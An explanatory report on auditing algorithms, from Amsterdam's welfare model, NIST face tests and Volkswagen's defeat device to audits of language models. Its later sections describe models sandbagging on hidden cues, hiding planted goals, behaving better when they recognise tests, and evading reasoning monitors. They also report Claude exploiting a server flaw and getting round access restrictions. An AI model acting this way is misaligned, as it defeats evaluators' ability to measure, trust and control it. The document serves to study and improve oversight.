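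To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. In one common method, a case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and label that would be expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. If group and label were unrelated, each group would have 50 applicants with that label. Each of the 40 therefore gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and each of the 60 gets 50/60 = 0.83. Amsterdam's weights went in the same direction, and the difference by nationality nearly disappeared in its tests.

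The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a mid-2023 pilot. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model, before the pilot | Corrected model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
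| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

In internal tests, the model had appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it increased the number of investigations and was no better at finding applications that deserved one. The city ended the project in November 2023.

Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That 2.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about three points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, the same relative difference would be well outside the margin of error. Lighthouse published the counts, so anyone can repeat the calculation with the real figures.

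The city's internal reports had already described much of this. But the reporters also looked at how the model treated parents, and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag them and that the correction had made this worse. The city said its own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Auditors who could only check the city's reports would have missed the problem.

The public description of Smart Check would have misled outsiders. *Researchworthiness*, the government's entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

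### What the reporters had to take on trust

Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, but saw no sign of this. The results largely matched internal reports that the city had not published. The results were also unflattering, which makes deliberate invention less likely.

An honest mistake was a more realistic concern. Developers usually set aside some past cases for testing, but when Amsterdam reran its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases. If some of the new test cases had been among the old training cases, the first model would have looked better than it was. The results for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same.

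The reporters could not investigate either problem by opening the file. They also could not study combinations of characteristics, because the tables divided applicants by only one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against women with a migration background. Testing this would have required another request to the city, and the work had already taken eight months.

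### Testing software without reading it

Face recognition companies are willing to have their software tested but want to keep the code secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests the software on photographs that the companies never see.

1. A company sends NIST its software in compiled form, already translated into machine instructions that people can't easily read. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST treats it as confidential and uses it only for the agreed test.
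2. NIST checks that the software gives exactly the same outputs on its computers as on the company's.
3. NIST runs the software on its own photographs. The software may not learn from them or contact any server. If it tries to make a connection, NIST stops all the company's tests and deletes its reports.
4. NIST publishes the results under the company's name. A company can withdraw without a record only until NIST receives the software.

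Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that companies may normally submit only once every four months, partly to stop them from adjusting their software to the test. Grother, who led the programme, told Route Fifty that hidden images reduce "the opportunities to cheat" (*How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018).

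*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) was NIST's largest study of differences between groups. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border files. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

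False matches between different people were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in some groups as in others. With high-quality immigration photographs, they were most common for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as common for women as for men. Failures to recognise the same person usually varied between groups by less than a factor of three.

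A tenfold difference matters most when the police search a large collection of photographs. If the software compares a face with N others one at a time, and each comparison has a chance r of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − r)^N

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets the threshold so that the false match rate, r, is 0.00003 overall for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region. In a collection of 1,000 such people, the chance of a false match is 3%. It rises to 26% for a group with ten times that error rate, and to 95% for a group with a hundred times that rate. Not all search software works this way, and in the 2019 study a few search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

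Testers could in principle have measured the same error rates by querying each company's servers. But the companies would then have received millions of government photographs and could have recognised the test.

The study did not explain the differences. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, but NIST did not examine the training data. NIST also does not test finished products, since a company can submit a prototype that it never sells. The study used no surveillance video and did not examine what people do with a match. According to the Federation of American Scientists article *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, US police had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken matches by March 2026. Testing the software alone could not have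 revealed the mistake in one of these cases, in which police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours although footage of the crime showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

### Proving which file the owner tested

NIST can rerun a test because it holds both the software and the photographs. An auditor who holds neither needs another way to know that the owner has not swapped or changed a file.

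A cryptographic hash can help show whether an owner has altered its model or data. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An owner could publish the hashes of its model and data before the auditors reveal their tests. In a later dispute, a court or regulator could use them to check whether a file was the original. For small files, the owner should add a long random string before hashing them, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

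If Amsterdam had kept the list of test cases and published its hash, an inspector could have confirmed that the rerun used the same people. The hash could not have recovered a lost list or shown that the records were true or that the committed model was the one in daily use.

A hash also doesn't prove that the owner calculated the results correctly. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a result follows from a file with a given hash, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the file. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes such proofs as promising for evaluations. It also mentions methods that try to detect a changed model from its answers alone, but says researchers need to better understand these methods' limits.

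### Software for remote execution

PySyft, a program developed by the non-profit OpenMined, organises the kind of exchange Lighthouse and Amsterdam had to arrange by hand. The owner loads its data onto a server and gives the researcher an invented dataset with the same structure. The researcher writes code, tests it on the invented data and submits it. If the owner approves the code, the server runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

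In 2023 OpenMined tried letting outsiders test systems at Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn while the companies kept the data or the code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). The pilots were part of the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online. OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, reports that LinkedIn let outside researchers query about 70 million rows of data connected to its recommendation algorithm.

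Totals alone can reveal private information. If an auditor asks how many of a city's residents the model flagged, then asks the same question about everyone except one named person, the difference between the answers shows whether the model flagged that person. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits therefore used differential privacy, which adds a small random amount, called noise, to each answer. An error of one or two would hide the named person and barely affect a count of 500, but it could make a count of five useless. Each answer also reveals a little information, so the owner has to limit the number of questions or add more noise. The noise and any limit on questions make it harder for auditors to study small groups or combinations of characteristics.

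The owner still decides which questions to approve. OpenMined itself warns in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that having the owner run an auditor's queries limits the auditor's ability to produce and verify results.

### Computers that neither side can look into

Amsterdam's officials saw the reporters' tests, and NIST holds the companies' software. A secure enclave could keep both sides' material secret. It is a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company operating the computer cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties can use an enclave.

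1. One party rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company.
2. The chip calculates hashes of the software running in the enclave and signs them with a secret key. The manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Most of the software is public, and the same source code always produces an identical file, so either party can build it independently and calculate the right hashes.
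4. Both parties approve the test code and send their secret material over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

A party can hide some of its code if the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the responses. Many of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, so this account comes from the parties that built the system.

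In an earlier trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* in 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran a small public model on five rows of public data with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time writing the code and agreeing on it. Reviewing a full audit would presumably take much longer.

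The parties using an enclave still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud company will not work together against them. They also have to trust the lowest layer of the chip's software, which the manufacturer keeps secret. Researchers have found security flaws in earlier enclaves. In Amsterdam, an enclave could have shown the reporters that their code ran unchanged, but not that the city had loaded every applicant's record or that the records were correct.

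### A legal right to platform data

In all these cases the owner chose to cooperate. Lighthouse waited years for data in Sweden, where the agency refused to share it, and encryption would not have helped. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes similar trouble for social media researchers since X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024.

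Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data held by online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers who want data that isn't public apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they are independent, can keep the data secure and need it to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. If it approves them, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

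This takes the final decision away from the owner, which none of the technical methods does. But the law would not have helped in Amsterdam or Sweden, because it does not cover welfare offices. It covers some AI companies only indirectly. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services.

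Researchers are still learning to use the system, and Slovenia's regulator scheduled an introductory event for them on 2 December 2026 (Hunsky 2026, *AKOS*). Researchers and platforms also disagree about what the law entitles researchers to. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell 2026) points out that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to offer only anonymous totals in datasets they have designed themselves. Totals were enough to reveal the errors in Amsterdam, but the reporters there had chosen what to count.

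## Is query access enough in principle?

Many auditors, like the reporters in Amsterdam, have reached sound findings from a system's outputs. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, disagreed within weeks in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

### Five objections and O'Neil's replies

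The first objection is that a system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that ordinary test cases don't provoke, such as those set off by a hidden trigger planted in a model (a backdoor). O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she gets all the historical data she can from companies or regulators and looks at how the system treated actual people.

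Casper and colleagues criticise query access, but O'Neil defends a different kind of access, which relies on recorded scores that somebody has to supply.

Casper and colleagues also object that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a system's parts separately, for example a model and the filter that screens its answers. O'Neil agrees, but thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave finding the fault to the people who repair it. This works as long as the system does not change. If only the filter prevents bad answers, an auditor who tests both parts together will pass the system, and that result may no longer hold once someone replaces the filter.

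Another complaint is that black-box tests can mislead, because a system may pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to pass them. O'Neil says that the reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests, but she does not address developers who prepare for the tests.

The two sides agree that methods for explaining a decision from outputs alone are often unreliable. O'Neil concludes that auditors should stop looking for explanations and test for harm instead. That approach suits an audit of a whole system better than a dispute about one person. Casper and colleagues point out that people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right in the EU to an explanation, which a group's error rate does not provide.

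Casper and colleagues say that queries reveal little about how to fix a problem. O'Neil doesn't consider this a flaw, because an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. Her concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but diagnosis can be valuable even when someone else does the repair. Obermeyer and colleagues provided such a diagnosis when they traced the bias in a health-care score to its label.

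Companies also have an interest in this argument. While lobbying over the AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs at random from ordinary use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

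p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and after 10,000 such tests, that it is below about 0.03%. The same formula gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate in ordinary use | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
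|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

An auditor would need about 3 million random queries for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in a million cases. Such a fault can still matter in a large system. The French family benefits agency scores more than 13 million households every month, so a fault this rare would affect about 13 of them each month.

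The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises a failure. One hundred random queries would have triggered the undisclosed function in New York's DNA program about 24 times, but the results would have looked normal.

Cen and Alur also note that a statistical test can reject the presumption that a system complies with a rule, but failing to reject it does not confirm compliance. They think New York's Local Law 144 does not account for this in requiring a "statistically significant" audit. If a hiring tool is fair and the auditor starts by presuming so, collecting more data will not produce a significant result except by chance.

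Even so, Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Queries provide evidence about the specific model in use, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design. An auditor can also test situations that have not yet occurred, which is not possible with O'Neil's historical records. Cen and Alur accept that queries don't provide evidence of developers' intentions, which matter in much of US law.

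### How knowledge of the program changes what queries prove

Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". A small amount of information about the system can supply those assumptions.

For example, the French benefits agency's 2014 model adds up one number for each of 33 variables and converts the total to a score. Suppose that each variable has four possible values and that an auditor knows the model works this way. The auditor can score one household, then change one answer at a time. Each score converts back to a raw total:

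raw total = ln(score / (1 − score))

If the auditor knows that the model is a simple sum, 1 + 33 × 3 = 100 queries are enough to work out how much every answer adds and calculate any household's score. Without that knowledge, the auditor could not rule out other programs that give the same 100 scores but different scores elsewhere. The auditor could therefore learn more from one sentence in a manual describing the model as a sum than from thousands of extra queries.

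Source code can also show auditors which inputs to test. The published version of *Accountable Algorithms* describes a hypothetical tax program that gives extra weight to people with a particular postcode, sex and birth month, a combination that would often identify one person. With 5,000 equally common postcodes, there are 5,000 × 2 × 12 = 120,000 combinations, so 10,000 random queries would have only about an 8% chance of including the right one. Someone reading the code could see the rule and confirm it with two queries.

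Yet the same article, which Kroll, Huey and colleagues circulated in draft as *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. They give several reasons why it may not be sufficient:

- Experts miss faults in code that anyone can read. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used internet security software, went unnoticed for two years despite expert review and commercial tools designed to find that class of error.
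- In machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from the data.
- A program can behave differently depending on the time of day or the version of other software it uses.
- People may still doubt that the owner applied the disclosed rule to their case.

Disclosure may be unnecessary because an owner can use hashes and zero-knowledge proofs to commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied the rule. Kroll and colleagues call this "procedural regularity", meaning that everyone faces the same rule, fixed before the owner knew whom it would affect. They acknowledge that the rule could still be bad policy. Kim (2017), replying in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that technical tools cannot guarantee an absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes. For example, a proof that the developer had applied the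 health-care score consistently would not have revealed the bias in its label.

Even full access to the code does not guarantee that an auditor can determine how a program behaves. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. White-box access still improves the evidence, and analysts can prove facts about particular programs, especially those designed to make such proofs possible.

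### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The arithmetic above depends on a system behaving the same way during a test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently when they were being tested.

Regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers and a driver following a published speed profile. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the limit on every route except a hilly rural one.

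The two worst cars had passed the official laboratory test, with emissions of roughly half and a third of the limit. Their higher emissions on the road were especially odd because the road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

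The road tests revealed the gap but did not establish its cause. After regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device", according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the software turned on full emissions controls only when it detected a test.

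In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software detected an emissions test. They studied firmware, the compiled program in the engine's control unit, and documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. Much of the firmware came from Volkswagen's own website for repair shops.

1. When the engine started, the software entered test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits, which ordinary driving also met.
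2. It then tracked how far the car had travelled against the time elapsed.
3. It compared this record with several pairs of curves, many of which closely followed official test cycles.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software switched to road mode and weakened the emissions controls.

The software treated every journey as a test until it could rule that out, because mistaking a test for an ordinary trip could have exposed the scheme, while the opposite mistake only made the car cleaner for a while. A firmware version from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, added a steering wheel check for some of the test curves. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees ruled out those tests.

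Contag and colleagues also wrote a program to search for this design. It took less than two minutes per file on average and found a likely defeat device in 406 of about 900 firmware files. But it searched for the curves, so it could not find a simpler device they had discovered in the Fiat 500X, which used a timer to keep emissions low for about as long as a typical test. An automated search of code can miss a fault with an unfamiliar design, as commercial tools missed Heartbleed.

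The Volkswagen case supports part of each side's argument. The cars consistently passed the official test, so O'Neil's standard of consistent passes is only as reliable as the tests. More laboratory runs would probably have produced the same result. Yet the researchers exposed the problem without opening the software, by measuring the cars in ordinary use, which is close to what O'Neil recommends. The code was most useful for showing that the gap between laboratory and road results was deliberate, and for finding how many versions of the software contained the device.

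Black-box results may not match how an AI system behaves in practice, because its owner could program it to respond differently to an auditor's account, and some language models can recognise a test without being programmed to. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, but later in the same paper they list ensuring this as a separate problem for auditors.

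### Owners who show auditors a fairer model

Researchers have studied this kind of deception mathematically. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes the usual fairness audit as a game. The auditor submits a set of cases, S, and receives a yes or no for each. The owner passes if

|d_S| ≤ ε

where d_S is the difference between two groups' selection rates in those cases and ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept.

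An owner who recognises the audit cases can pass by changing a few answers. The invented welfare office flagged 50 of 100 claimants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. If the auditor accepts a gap of five percentage points, the office can pass by removing 25 flags from group A during the audit, then go back to flagging half of the group.

Repeating an audit's queries later may not expose the deception. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 people from a population of 100,000, with both groups equally represented in the sample and in the population. A flexible model could produce no gap between the groups among those 1,000 people and a 30-point gap among everyone else. The gap across the whole population would be 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 points, but repeating the auditor's queries would return the same answers as before.

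*Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that no strategy for selecting queries can do better than choosing them uniformly at random if the owner can choose from a sufficiently flexible class of models. This is because such a model's answers to some queries do not constrain what it does with other inputs. Strategically chosen queries help only if the auditor knows of a limit on what the model can do, such as that it is a simple sum. The 2026 paper adds limits on what an audit can certify with a finite number of queries when the owner manipulates the deployed model.

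Auditors can make deception harder if they know the right answers to some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that shows auditors a lenient content moderation model and then returns to a stricter, biased one. Its method combines queries with the auditor's own labelled data. A platform that changes its answers to hide bias may get some of the labelled cases wrong, and the unexpected errors can reveal the manipulation.

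In the welfare example, the office's model is right about 144 of the 200 claimants (72%). If the office removes 25 of group A's 50 flags at random, it will withdraw 15 correct flags and 10 mistaken ones on average, lowering accuracy to 69.5%. With only 200 cases, the margin of error is about six points, so the auditor would not notice the drop. If the model had been almost always right, the same 25 changes would have lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. This suggests that the method offers more protection against owners of accurate models. The auditor also needs a good idea of how accurate the real model is.

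*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes other defences. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets an auditor get answers for some cases in a larger set without the owner learning which ones. The owner would then have to falsify answers throughout the set to be sure of passing. Other researchers replace queries with cryptographic proofs of fairness.

These defences assume an honest auditor, but the paper also considers one who colludes with the owner. A proof can show that someone calculated a result correctly, but not that the answers fed into the calculation came from the real model. Collusion is a realistic concern where companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do under Local Law 144.

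Historical records avoid one form of manipulation because the system produced them before the auditor arrived. But an owner can select which records to hand over, and the same paper lists biased samples among known ways to mislead an audit. ProPublica faced less of this risk because it obtained COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office instead of the vendor. An auditor who depends on the vendor could check a sample against letters or scores held by the people concerned.

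### A known harm or an unknown fault

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides asking different questions. O'Neil wants to know whether a system causes a known kind of harm to the people it already affects. Complete records of scores and outcomes are usually better evidence of that than the model's weights. Casper and colleagues also want to know whether a system has faults that nobody has thought to test for. Queries can reveal such a fault but cannot rule it out without further knowledge of the system, and even full access may leave some doubt.

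How much that doubt matters depends on what one failure could do and who can cause it. If a welfare model wrongly flags one claim in a million, a caseworker may be able to correct the mistake. But a backdoor's failure rate under random testing is a poor measure of its danger, because someone who knows the trigger can use it every time.

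## Does deeper access help auditors find more in language models?

A welfare model takes the same details about every claimant and returns one number, and an investigation can later show whether the claimant made a mistake. A language model accepts any text, and its tasks can range from answering a medical question to writing and running programs for ten hours. Most of this work has no outcome records. An auditor therefore can't calculate a single false positive rate and has to decide what kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

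Deeper access to a language model can also include more than it did for welfare models. As a language model processes text, it calculates internal numbers called activations. An auditor with the model's weights can read or alter these, or train the model further. Many models also write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and the company decides whether an auditor sees it.

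Researchers compare these kinds of access by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### Human teams and planted faults

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model and three found the aim. One model and four teams are too few to establish whether access to the weights, access to the training data or the teams' skill made the difference, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

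Two techniques from that experiment need neither weights nor training data. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information that the model has learned to leave out of its replies. In the other, the auditor has the model continue plain text without the chat format. Both require control over the exact input, which an ordinary chat window does not give.

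Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested access more directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by giving one team of auditors more access in stages. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test, which matters because companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. Of the five models the auditors received, two performed worse than they could unless the input contained a hidden cue. The other three were harmless, though two had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

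The auditors had the weights from the start. In the first stage, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's activations whether it is being deceptive. In the second stage, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. The table gives the probability of sandbagging they assigned to each model.

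| Model | Truth | First stage | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first stage and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. After the first stage, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

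Training exposed Cedar because a single correct example restored its full performance. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the test where Oak was sandbagging, but later analysis indicated that it would have worked there too. However, the training improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof.

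The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits. The auditors would have given somewhat better first answers if they had trusted the probes more. They went from one correct answer to two in the second stage, but they had more time as well as more access, and there were only five models, so the gain is weak evidence about the value of training access in general.

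### An automated auditor with 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

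The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Control over the exact input | 58.0% |
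| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control over the exact input | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Control over the exact input | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | Control over the exact input | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied inputs and returned all the answers. Without the helper, the agent often did not use the tools it had. It never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where that tool was available.

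Tools that used the weights never beat the best of these query tools. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, the five weight-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations instead, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger training against confessing, the weight-based tools made the agent three to four percentage points less successful than chat alone. On the hardest models, no tool, including the query tools, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

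Weight-based tools did help with particular behaviours. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest group, ordinary chat exposed this in one of 16 investigations. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, raised this to eight. Features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. But two of the query tools succeeded in 15. None of the weight-based tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent made that model write users' messages, the model generated text from fictional users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then inferred the favouritism.

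The agent also had trouble interpreting the tools' output. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the faking. Altering activations to encourage honesty led models to admit to faults they did not have.

So the experiment partly measures the skill of a small model, and a better investigator might get more from the same activations. But training a model to have one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, which should have favoured the weight-based tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared activations from before and after such training, and identified what the training was about much more accurately than by asking questions. An outsider would need both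 versions of the model to do this.

### Models that recognise a test

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed that probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using only Llama 3.3 70B's activations. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, so the model may already represent these tests as artificial.

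A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who only counted covert actions in the original responses would have recorded 13.2%. The 24.2% figure may not be the rate in ordinary use, because editing a model's reasoning may affect it in other ways.

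An auditor can measure part of this effect with queries. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment. Telling a model that it is in a test is also much easier than convincing it that it isn't.

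The 0.3% limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests holds only if the model behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 provide evidence, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises every test, the auditor learns nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which used activations to look for unstated awareness of a test and found it at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need the full reasoning, activations, and the ability to train models and suppress their awareness of tests. It carries out such evaluations and would benefit from this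 access, but the o3 experiment does show why queries alone may not be enough.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

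In one of the tests, described in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way if they would take such a student up to about six minutes. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

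Activations may become more important as a result, but measuring awareness is not enough to correct a test result. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. An outsider with the 43% figure still cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse in ordinary use, or by how much.

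### What the companies' own records contained

Records of what models do in practice reveal some misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

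An outsider with query access could have given Claude similar tasks and watched for similar behaviour. But the outsider could not have learned that Claude had already done these things, because they happened in the company's own tests and internal use. A website owner might have noticed a strange form without knowing that a language model had sent it.

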